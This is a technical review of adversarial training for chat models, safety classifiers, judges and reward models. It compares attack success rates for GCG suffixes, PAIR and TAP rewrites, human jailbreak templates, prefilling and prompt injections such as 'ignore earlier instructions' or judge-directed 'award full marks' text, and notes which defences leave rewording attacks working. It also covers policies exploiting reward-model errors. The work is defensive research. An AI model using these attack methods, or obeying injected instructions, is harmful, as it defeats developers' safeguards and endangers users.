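HarmBench has 320 text-only test requests. The table gives the attack success rates for R2D2's model and for Zephyr, the chat model built on the same base without adversarial training.

| Attack | How it works | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Sends the harmful request unchanged | 67.8% | 15.0% |
| GCG | Searches for a suffix, testing swaps at every position | 69.4% | 6.3% |
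| AutoPrompt | Searches for a suffix, testing swaps at one position per step | 59.7% | 5.0% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten prompts with a genetic algorithm | 75.6% | 17.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Puts the request into fixed templates that people wrote | 66.5% | 13.7% |
| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite the request again and again | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | Has a language model explore a branching tree of rewrites | 67.8% | 61.9% |

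This AutoDAN differs from the gradient-based method of the same name. The paper's text gives a slightly lower figure, 5.9%, for GCG on the model trained with R2D2.

The robustness carried over very well to AutoPrompt, unsurprisingly, since AutoPrompt and GCG differ mainly in how they pick candidates. It hardly carried over to PAIR and TAP, attacks in which a language model rewrites each request. PAIR's success rate was only 19% lower on R2D2's model than on Zephyr, and TAP's was 9% lower.

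The contrast is sharper for the 159 self-contained test requests. R2D2's model complied with 1.3% of them when they were asked plainly, and GCG never succeeded. TAP succeeded on 78.6%, compared with 84.3% on Zephyr. So for these requests, the training gave little protection against rewording.

PAIR and TAP adapt to the model they attack, while the human templates are fixed, but Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest that this difference doesn't explain most of the gap in success rates. Prompts that TAP had written against GPT-4 succeeded 54.9% of the time on R2D2's model without any adaptation to it. Adapting the prompts to that model added only 7 points.

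Readable text alone isn't enough, though. When a language model wrote prompts without feedback from any model, 7.1% worked on R2D2's model, compared with 61.2% on Zephyr. Showing the language model earlier prompts, chosen because they made the target reply likely, raised the success rate on R2D2's model to 43.1%. The natural attacks that succeed therefore seem to be those optimised on this model or another.

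Mazeika and colleagues note that R2D2 helped least against methods unlike GCG, and similarly suggest that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

### Learning to refuse at all

The large fall in the success rate of human jailbreaks may not show that training on gibberish also helps against some readable attacks, because the success rate of plain requests fell equally. Both rates are 52.8 points lower on R2D2's model than on Zephyr. In proportion, the success rates of plain requests, human jailbreaks and AutoDAN all fell by 77% to 79%.

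Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful outputs. It complied with two-thirds of the plain requests, so most attacks could raise that rate only a little. R2D2's training included harmful requests paired with refusals, and a model that learns to refuse such requests will also refuse many of them inside a familiar role-play template. The suffixes may have contributed nothing to R2D2's improvement over Zephyr on those prompts.

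A control experiment could separate the two explanations by training the same base model with the same losses on the same harmful requests, without the suffixes. If human jailbreaks failed just as often against this model, the improvement would have come from learning to refuse.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, ran a control much like this one on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained on harmful requests that a language model had written, without token search, using an away loss and a toward loss modelled on R2D2's. A penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary conversations protected the trained model's general ability.

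| Attack | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the reply) | 48.8% | 13.5% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% |

Refusal training without any adversarial suffixes cut GCG's success rate by 80% but didn't help against PAIR. R2D2 shows much the same pattern, so a good part of its resistance to GCG may also have come from the requests and refusals rather than the compute-intensive search. The refusal-trained model still complied with every harmless request in a test set that GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones, so the gain didn't come from refusing everything in that style.

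The rise in PAIR's success rate may not be real. After reading the replies, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the successes their automatic judge counted were false positives. Training can also reduce PAIR's success rate, which fell to 3.3% after they added perturbations of the model's internal activations.

Their experiment doesn't fully settle the question about R2D2, because Llama 3 8B Instruct already refused more than 90% of plain requests before the extra training, while R2D2 started from a model that had never learned to refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues also got a different result in their control on Gemma, where training on requests and refusals alone lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points. Refusal training apparently helps against suffixes much more in some models or training set-ups than in others.

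### When a suffix makes refusal more likely

Each of HarmBench's *contextual* requests comes with a passage that it refers to. One, for example, pairs a profile of a voter with a request for an email persuading her of a false story about election fraud. R2D2's model refused these requests much less reliably than self-contained ones, so we can see how a suffix affects it. The table gives success rates on the 81 contextual test requests.

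| Input | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 87.7% | 50.6% |
| With a suffix that GCG found on the model itself | 91.4% | 23.5% |
| With suffixes that GCG found on four other models | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| With a suffix from GBDA | 80.0% | 0.7% |
| In a human jailbreak template | 89.8% | 35.8% |
| Rewritten by TAP | 91.4% | 76.5% |

On Zephyr, unreadable suffixes made little difference. On the R2D2 model, they more than halved compliance, even though the search had chosen them to increase it. The percentages correspond to 41 successes out of 81 for plain requests and 19 out of 81 with GCG suffixes, a gap too large to be chance. With suffixes found on other models, no attack succeeded.

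This is fairly direct evidence that R2D2's model learned to react to odd text. The training built something like a perplexity filter into the model, and TAP's readable prompts pass it as they pass a real one. The model may react to more than odd text, because human templates also lowered compliance on these requests. The success rates also don't separate refusals from garbled replies, so the suffixes may sometimes have confused the model instead of making it refuse.

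Refusing was correct for all of these requests, whatever the reason, but a safety classifier with the same tendency would also flag harmless text.

### From readable training data to token search

Transfer can also run the other way. If training on readable examples protected a model from suffixes, developers could skip the search altogether.

Jain and colleagues trained models on data in which one example in five was a human-written harmful prompt answered with a fixed refusal. This training didn't stop adversarial suffixes, but the models had also barely learned to refuse harmful requests without a suffix.

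| Training | Plain harmful requests | With suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% |
| Llama, with one harmful prompt in five | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca (the first model), trained further with the same mix | 89% | 95% |

Training for three passes over the mixed data lowered compliance with plain requests by only one point, so this recipe's failure is weak evidence about human-written data in general.

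HarmBench offers a better, though unintended, comparison. Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat both started from Llama 2. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on conversations with commercial chatbots, while Meta put Llama 2 Chat through several rounds of manual red-teaming.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| Human jailbreaks | 38.9% | 0.7% |
| AutoDAN | 66.3% | 0.0% |
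| PAIR | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| TAP | 51.7% | 9.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 56.6% | 16.6% |
| GCG | 65.9% | 31.9% |

Llama 2 Chat shows nearly the opposite pattern to R2D2's model. It resists readable attacks, including the PAIR and TAP rewrites that got past R2D2, and is most vulnerable to GCG. Even so, GCG succeeded only about half as often on it as on Vicuna. Robustness to readable attacks appears to have partly carried over to token search, but this evidence is suggestive at best because Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna differ in far more than red-teaming.

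The most favourable evidence comes from work on prompt injection. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) trained models to ignore instructions in text that the models should treat as data. They built the training data automatically from ordinary instruction examples by adding an instruction from one example to the end of another's data. For instance, a request for a function that recognises prime numbers might end with a question about dinosaurs. The correct reply gives the function, and the incorrect reply answers the question.

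In 90% of the examples, the extra instruction followed the data. In the other 10%, a fake answer to the original task came before the instruction, as if the model had already finished the task. Chen and colleagues then used DPO to train the models to prefer the correct reply, without any token search.

In the test, the data ended with an instruction to print a particular word, an instruction that had not appeared in training. GCG then searched for a suffix that would make the trained model obey it. The test compared SecAlign with StruQ, an earlier method that trains on similar injections but only makes the correct reply more likely. The table gives GCG's success rates.

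| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 15% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 84% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 7B | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 41% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 43% | 9% |

Training on simple, readable injections thus gave strong protection against suffixes the models had never seen. A later replication, *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), found higher GCG success rates, 6% on Llama 3 8B Instruct and 18% on Mistral 7B Instruct, and attributed the difference to a probable error in the original test.

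Chen and colleagues attribute SecAlign's advantage over StruQ to its use of incorrect replies in training, which teach the model what to avoid. In their experiments with Llama 7B, the average log-probability of the wrong reply fell to about −140 with StruQ and about −300 with SecAlign. An evaluator with only two possible verdicts gets this benefit automatically, because raising the probability of the correct verdict lowers the probability of the wrong one.

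SecAlign's protection also extended to other readable injections. On a benchmark of 9,100 different injected tasks, one attack told Llama 3 8B Instruct to ignore its earlier instructions. SecAlign training cut the attack's success rate from 64.0% to 6.5% when the injection came at the end of the data, from 39.5% to 3.6% when it came in the middle, and from 54.7% to 11.0% when it came at the start. The trained model was therefore more vulnerable to injections at the start than at the end, where they appeared during training, much as Howe and colleagues found for classifiers.

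These results don't show that readable data is better than suffixes. Chen and colleagues considered adding GCG's injections to the training data but estimated that this would take thousands of GPU-hours even for a small dataset, so they have no model trained on suffixes for comparison. The tasks also differ. A model can defeat an injection by ignoring everything in the data that looks like an instruction, but to refuse a harmful request it has to recognise the harm, however the request is worded.

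### What carries over to classifiers and judges

Developers of image classifiers faced the same problem earlier. Jain and colleagues write that adversarial training makes these classifiers resistant to only a narrow class of attacks. If a classifier has learned to withstand tiny changes to pixels, an attacker can try a different kind of change, such as visibly altering the image without changing its meaning.

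The evidence for text classifiers is mixed and mostly covers attacks similar to GCG. Howe and colleagues' classifiers became more robust to BEAST, which builds suffixes from a language model's predictions, so they should read more like ordinary text than GCG's. But BEAST only adds a string to the end of an otherwise unchanged input, so this result gives little evidence about robustness to users who rewrite a harmful message from scratch, as PAIR and TAP do with requests.

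Some natural errors of safety classifiers occur on ordinary, readable text. Mazeika and colleagues tested several classifiers on replies that begin with a refusal and then give the harmful content anyway. Llama Guard classified only 50.8% of them correctly, which is close to chance, while GPT-4 with a grading prompt scored 89.0%. HarmBench's own classifier scored 95.7%. Its developers had trained it over 15 rounds, in which they generated replies from handwritten templates and trained it on those where it disagreed with GPT-4. Some of the templates may have resembled the test cases, so this result is not clear evidence of transfer. Still, there is no obvious reason why training on gibberish suffixes would have corrected an error that depends on the order of two readable passages.

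Classifier results can have their own version of the plain-request confound. Suppose that training raises the logit for "harmful" by 2 on every input, relative to the logit for "harmless". A readable attack that the classifier used to pass by a margin of 1 is now flagged by the same margin, so the attack success rate falls for every kind of attack. A harmless text that used to pass by 1.5 is now flagged too. The classifier hasn't learned anything about attacks, and its developer could have had the same effect by moving the threshold. To rule this out, a developer should set the thresholds of the old and new classifiers so that both flag the same share of harmless texts before comparing their attack success rates.

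Judges may benefit more from SecAlign's approach than from R2D2's. A judge should treat the answer it grades as data, so an instruction in that answer to award full marks is a prompt injection. Chen and colleagues tested a similar task by asking Llama 3 8B Instruct to rewrite sentences more concisely when the sentences were themselves instructions. In a manual check of 50 cases, the undefended model treated the sentence as text to rewrite 16% of the time, compared with 52% after SecAlign training. This is a large improvement, but the trained model still mishandled nearly half the cases. SecAlign training would not help with answers that contain no instruction, such as the bare opening phrases that fooled Zhao and colleagues' judges.

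### Reward models

Direct tests on reward models are scarce, so most claims about them are inferred from how they work. The pairwise training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so lowering every score by 3 points changes neither the rankings nor the loss. A reward model therefore can't improve its rankings just by becoming stricter, the way a classifier can lower its attack success rate. If it ranks readable bad answers more accurately after training on suffixes, it must have learned something about the answers.

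The other half of the plain-request confound also looks smaller. R2D2's base model had never learned to refuse, so it had a lot to learn from the requests alone. An existing reward model usually already scores a plain wrong answer below a right one. The invented scores below illustrate how little it would learn from such pairs.

| Pair | Score of right answer | Score of wrong answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
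| Plain wrong answer | 5 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Wrong answer with a suffix | 5 | 9 | 4.02 |
| Wrong answer with a confident opening | 5 | 6 | 1.31 |

The plain pair has a small loss, so it would barely change the weights, and nearly all the learning from the first two pairs would come from the suffix. In refusal training, by contrast, the loss can stay high for a request that the model already refuses, because the model may word its refusal differently from the training data. That could be why refusal training changed Llama 3 8B Instruct so much even though the model already refused most plain requests.

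The confident opening in the third row is a natural attack. Training on suffixes would help against it only if it and the suffix raise the score for a shared reason. For one small reward model, GCG found answers made of relevant words in broken English, so a shared reason is conceivable. R2D2's results are evidence against one, since its model resisted suffixes almost completely but still complied with most of TAP's rewrites.

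The difference between the two kinds of attack probably also matters more for reward models than for classifiers. A policy in training keeps rewriting its answers in response to the score, which makes it more like PAIR or TAP than like a fixed template. If reward models behave as R2D2's chat model did, training on suffixes would leave them most vulnerable to this kind of repeated rewriting. Testing them against a fixed list of bad answers, or a new token search, would not reveal this weakness.

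## Do other sources of adversarial data work better, alone or mixed in?

Training on GCG suffixes taught R2D2's chat model to resist suffixes but helped much less against reworded requests, and the search took a lot of computation. Developers can instead perturb token vectors directly, train a language model to write attacks, or pay people to write them with the help of software. They can also mix these sources with each other or with token search.

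### Perturbing token vectors

Xhonneux and colleagues propose two training methods for chat models, CAT and CAPO, which use the same attack. It starts from a harmful request $x$ and a harmful reply $\hat{y}$, and repeatedly shifts the vectors of the request's tokens in the direction that makes the reply more likely:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

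Here $\delta$ is the shift and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attack takes 10 steps and keeps each token's shift inside a ball. For most models, the ball's radius is 5% to 10% of the average length of a token vector, but the paper's appendix lists 30% for two of the CAT models.

CAT then trains the model with toward, away and utility losses, much as R2D2 does, using seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. CAPO needs no ordinary data. If $y$ is the refusal, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $p_0$ the original model, CAPO's loss is

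$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat{y} \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is zero when the attacked model's preference for the refusal is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as strong as the original model's without an attack. A stronger preference raises the loss again, so training does not push the model past this point.

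Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests, so each request is worth 2.5 points.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
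| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |

(The paper's table labels the last row CAPO, but its text gives the same PAIR result for CAT.)

Resistance to perturbed vectors clearly carried over to GCG's suffixes, but less reliably to PAIR's rewording. Against PAIR, CAT made no difference on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. CAPO did better on Phi-3-mini, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless short commands. But an attack that first shows the model 64 examples of compliance succeeded on the CAPO-trained model 17.5% of the time.

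The Zephyr result for PAIR may also overstate the model's robustness. *MixAT* (2025) reports another test of the published CAT model, in which GCG again succeeded 5% of the time but PAIR succeeded 42.5% of the time.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why training on small shifts to existing tokens should protect a model against 20 new ones. It studies a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input, and derives a bound on this model's error under suffix attacks. The bound shrinks as the perturbations in training get larger. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under their attack and its loss under GCG, though their reported p-value (0.0075) implies that they compared only four models.

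Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the robustness either. With no limit on the size of the shift, the attack drove the loss to zero on every trained model tested, so the gradients still led to harmful replies.

### How much computation it saves

Xhonneux and colleagues claim that their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. They count 165.6 million passes through the model for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, so R2D2 needs about 299 times as many passes as CAPO and 708 times as many as CAT.

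Xhonneux and colleagues' count for R2D2 is probably too high, since Mazeika and colleagues' settings give only about 10 million passes. That would be about 19 times as many as CAPO needs and 44 times as many as CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues also timed one R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on one A100. At that speed, 2,000 updates would take 871 GPU-hours, but Mazeika and colleagues report 128 for the whole run. *MixAT* estimates that training Zephyr costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. So continuous training probably reduces compute by a factor of ten to forty, not several hundred.

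Using fewer attack steps may reduce computation further. A one-step version of CAPO cut GCG's success rate on Gemma to 7.5%, slightly lower than the ten-step version did, but Gemma lost somewhat more general ability.

### Perturbing deeper layers

*Latent adversarial training* perturbs a model's hidden states instead of its token vectors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as otherwise the usual loop of attack and training. One variant, in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama 3 8B. Another, described in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), trains the model with the internal features associated with refusal removed, so that it has to learn to refuse without them.

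The results depend heavily on the settings. *MixAT* reports tests of a published version of Llama 3 8B that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained this way. GCG succeeded on none of the requests, PAIR succeeded on 20%, and at least one of the attacks succeeded on 40%, compared with 90% for the original model. When the *MixAT* researchers repeated the training with the public code, GCG succeeded on 17.5%, PAIR on 37.5%, and at least one of the attacks on 67.5%.

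After one version of the training, PAIR attacks still succeeded against Zephyr 85% of the time and GCG attacks 45%. Another version cut these rates to 27.5% and 20%, but the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

### Continuous training for safety classifiers

One advantage of perturbing vectors to train a classifier is that the attack can directly raise the probability of the wrong verdict, without a target reply. But the perturbed vectors don't correspond to any text, so nobody can read an example to check its label. The developer has to assume that a small shift doesn't turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

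Labelling is harder for the detector in *STShield* (2025), a chat model that ends each reply with an extra token marking whether the exchange is a jailbreak. During training, the attack perturbs a harmful request to get past both the model's refusals and this verdict. Since the attack sometimes fails, a separate evaluator decides which verdict is correct, and the detector can learn that evaluator's mistakes.

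*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* compares evaluators and reports that Llama Guard 3 almost never raised false alarms on ordinary conversations, but was much less accurate on adversarial ones, particularly those from adaptive attacks. A developer who uses one classifier to label training data for another should therefore check a sample of the labels by hand.

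### Attackers trained against reward models

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin and colleagues train a language model to find answers that a reward model overrates. To recognise bad answers without human labels, their method, Adv-RM, looks for answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.

Let $R_1$ be the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker's reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

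$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that any answer below the threshold gets a lower reward than any answer above it. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so the attacker gets the most reward for answers that the second model scores low. Invented scores show the effect with $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0.

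| Answer | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | −13.5 |
| Bad answer that fools only the target | 1.5 | −2 | 21.5 |
| Bad answer that fools both models | 1.5 | 1.5 | −13.5 |

The last row shows the method's main limitation, which Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If both reward models make the same error, nothing directs the attacker toward it.

The Adv-RM paper tested whether disagreement indicates poor quality by using a third reward model to represent the true preferences. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 among ordinary answers, but −0.70 among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger. Adv-RM therefore keeps only answers with much more disagreement than is normal for an ordinary model's answers.

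Each answer that passes this filter becomes the rejected answer in a training pair, alongside a preferred ordinary answer with an above-average score. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch, then repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the final policies worse, possibly because the attacker's answers were too similar to one another.

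The Adv-RM paper compared its attacks with those of TextFooler, which replaces words in an ordinary answer with synonyms. An attack counted as a success if the reward model preferred the altered or adversarial answer but human judges preferred the other one.

| Reward model | Adv-RM | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83.0% | 13.2% |
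| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 78.9% | 17.9% |

These figures come from about 50 answers for each method, and they depend heavily on the judge. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Adv-RM's success rate was 71% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 24% with Llama 405B.

TextFooler is a weak adversary here because it is designed to preserve the meaning of a good answer and so rarely produces a bad one. It also doesn't use gradients, so the comparison gives no evidence about GCG, which could add a suffix to an answer that is already wrong.

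Adv-RM found errors on both readable and unreadable text. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to answers with no punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model and not at all between the other two.

Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies on the hardened reward models, the most important test for reinforcement learning. With real preference data, the policies kept improving on their starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. With simulated preferences, the best policy was only slightly better, but its quality fell much less as training continued. Adv-RM therefore helps mainly because policies exploit the reward model's errors later or not at all.

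A simpler method called RRM, which uses answers to unrelated prompts as additional bad examples, was also quite effective but less stable. The hardened reward model scored slightly higher on RewardBench (84.0% compared with 83.3%).

The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as training the reward model and policy in the ordinary way. Nobody has trained a reward model on GCG suffixes and then trained a policy on it, so it isn't clear whether token search would produce the same benefit.

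*DARWIN* (2026) describes a similar loop for a safety classifier, starting from an existing classifier, Qwen3Guard. An attacker disguises prompts without changing their intent and stops when the classifier gives the wrong verdict. It disguises both harmless and harmful prompts, so the classifier can't simply learn that strange formatting means harm. The labels are correct only if the attacker really preserves the intent.

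### People with a search tool

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used gradients to help people write attacks. They trained a classifier to read a short excerpt from a story and flag any continuation in which a character is injured. Contractors then tried to write continuations with injuries that the classifier would miss.

The tool highlights the words that most affect the injury score, measured by the size of the gradient at each token's embedding. When the contractor clicks on a word, the tool lists possible replacements, ranked by how much each lowers the score. The gradient only suggests where to change the text. A masked language model proposes replacements that fit the context, so the result stays readable.

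The table gives the average time that contractors needed to find one successful attack.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool saved 35% to 41% of the contractors' time, and adversarial training roughly doubled the time they needed. The increase without the tool is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.5 times.

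The training data came from three sources: 1,492 attacks that people wrote unaided, 12,514 paraphrases by GPT-3, and 4,904 rewrites made with the tool. Ziegler and colleagues kept the total amount of training data constant, so the improvement didn't come from more examples. The final classifier was as accurate as the original on ordinary text, and each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries at the strict thresholds chosen for filtering.

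Most attacks on the final classifier also worked on the earlier ones, which suggests that they exposed old errors rather than new ones created by training. These attacks also tended to describe less obvious injuries. However, the researchers themselves found more blatant failures with the same tool, so the contractors' results probably overstate the classifier's robustness.

### Cost and labels

The cost per example varies much less among token search, trained attackers and people than one might expect. The table uses the times above and Mazeika and colleagues' estimate for GCG.

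| Source | Time per example | Readable | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 GPU-minutes | Usually not | The original text |
| Perturbed vectors (CAT) | Under 1 GPU-second | Not text at all | The original text |
| Adv-RM | About 12 GPU-minutes | Sometimes | Disagreement between reward models |
| Person with a tool | 13 minutes of work | Yes | Other people |

The figure for Adv-RM is the 192 GPU-hours needed to train an attacker divided by the 1,000 pairs used for training. A person's time usually costs more than a GPU's. A GCG example costs about 50 cents at $1.50 per GPU-hour, the rate that *MixAT*'s estimate for R2D2 implies. Thirteen minutes of a person's work at $15 an hour costs $3.25, excluding the cost of checking the label.

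The checks are necessary because many of the attack texts don't clearly contain an injury. Contractors were supposed to submit only texts they believed contained one, but labellers confirmed an injury in just 46% of the unaided attacks and 62% of the tool-assisted ones used for training, and in 21% of GPT-3's paraphrases. Many of the classifier's apparent errors were therefore correct or debatable. Token search rarely has this problem when it adds a suffix to a harmful text, an advantage that success rates don't measure.

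### Combining readable attacks with perturbations

*MixAT* tests whether a mixture works better than its parts. Its readable data comes from PAP, in which a language model rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. In half of the training batches, MixAT perturbs the vectors of these rewrites, so the perturbation starts from a prompt that is already adversarial. In the other half, it perturbs the plain requests.

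The table gives results for Zephyr on 40 harmful requests. The "any attack" column counts a request if at least one tested attack succeeded. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training data | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
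| Rewrites only | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Perturbations only (CAT) | 25% | 27.5% | 55% | 12.5% | 0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Both, in separate batches | 2.5% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Both, combined (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

PAP was the only one of these attacks in MixAT's basic training data. Training on the mixture protected the model better than training on rewrites alone against every attack left out. It also protected the model much better than training on perturbations alone against TAP and PAIR, but no better against GCG. The two parts complemented each other, since training on rewrites did little against GCG and training on perturbations left the model vulnerable to reworded prompts.

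TAP and PAIR aren't entirely new to a model trained on PAP, because a language model rewords the request in all three. A measured rate of zero on 40 requests could also reflect a true rate of up to about 9%.

On Zephyr, MixAT's model answered more of the harmless requests than CAT's, so over-refusal can't explain MixAT's advantage there. Over-refusal could explain part of the advantage on Qwen2.5-14B. PAIR succeeded 7.5% of the time against MixAT's model and 72.5% against CAT's, but MixAT's model answered only 40.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 52.4% for CAT's. In a safety classifier, a similar increase in refusals would mean many more false alarms.

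MixAT's advantage over CAT didn't hold against GCG on every model. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time after MixAT training and 7.5% after CAT training.

The MixAT paper also tests a static version of the method, which generates all the attacks against the original model. The share of requests on which at least one attack worked rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. (The paper's main table gives 15% instead of 12.5% for Zephyr.) Updating the attacks during training therefore matters for mixtures too.

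PAIR's success rates should be compared only within a paper, because they vary widely between papers even on the same model. Against R2D2's published model, PAIR succeeded 7.5% of the time in *MixAT*'s tests, 47.8% in those of Mazeika and colleagues, and 60% in the main results of Xhonneux and colleagues.

### Adding token search to the mixture

The version of MixAT with GCG shows what token search adds to training on other attacks. GCG supplied 10% of the training samples, using 100-step searches, and the researchers perturbed the vectors of these samples too. GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr, from 22.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3, and from 5% to 2.5% on Qwen2.5-14B.

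There was little sign of a benefit against other attacks. TAP and PAIR succeeded slightly more often on Zephyr, but only by one or two requests. Training cost rose from about $11 to $80, and Zephyr refused 44% of harmless requests instead of 26%. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-14B refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before.

Adding token search data to a mixture seems to be useful mainly for protecting a model against token search. It would be worth including for a safety classifier that attackers can query or download. The case is weaker for a reward model if the policy trained against it is unlikely to write the kind of strings that token search finds.

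### Gemini's adversarial fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues used a mixture of attacks to train Gemini 2.5 against indirect prompt injections. They ran TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search on a wide range of simulated conversations, then used the results to generate thousands more attacks. For each successful attack, they produced a safe response by adding a warning to the prompt, and a classifier removed any response that still followed the injected instruction. They fine-tuned Gemini on the remaining responses and trained it with reinforcement learning.

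The table compares new attacks on Gemini 2.5 with attacks on the earlier Gemini 2.0. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| TAP (readable) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

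Although the training data included readable attacks, the model became much more robust to unreadable ones. A readable attack can vary in many more ways that still make sense to the model, so examples from TAP may cover only a small part of what TAP can produce. Shi and colleagues suggest another reason, that Gemini 2.5 is more capable and so may follow readable instructions better.

These results don't show whether the mixture worked better than its parts did alone. Shi and colleagues left out tools and conversations, but not types of attack, and they report no results for a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training.

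Results from old attacks can be misleading. On 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18% on Gemini 2.5, but a new TAP search on the calendar tool succeeded 94.6% of the time. Adding a written warning to the prompt cut TAP's success rate to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 without adversarial training.
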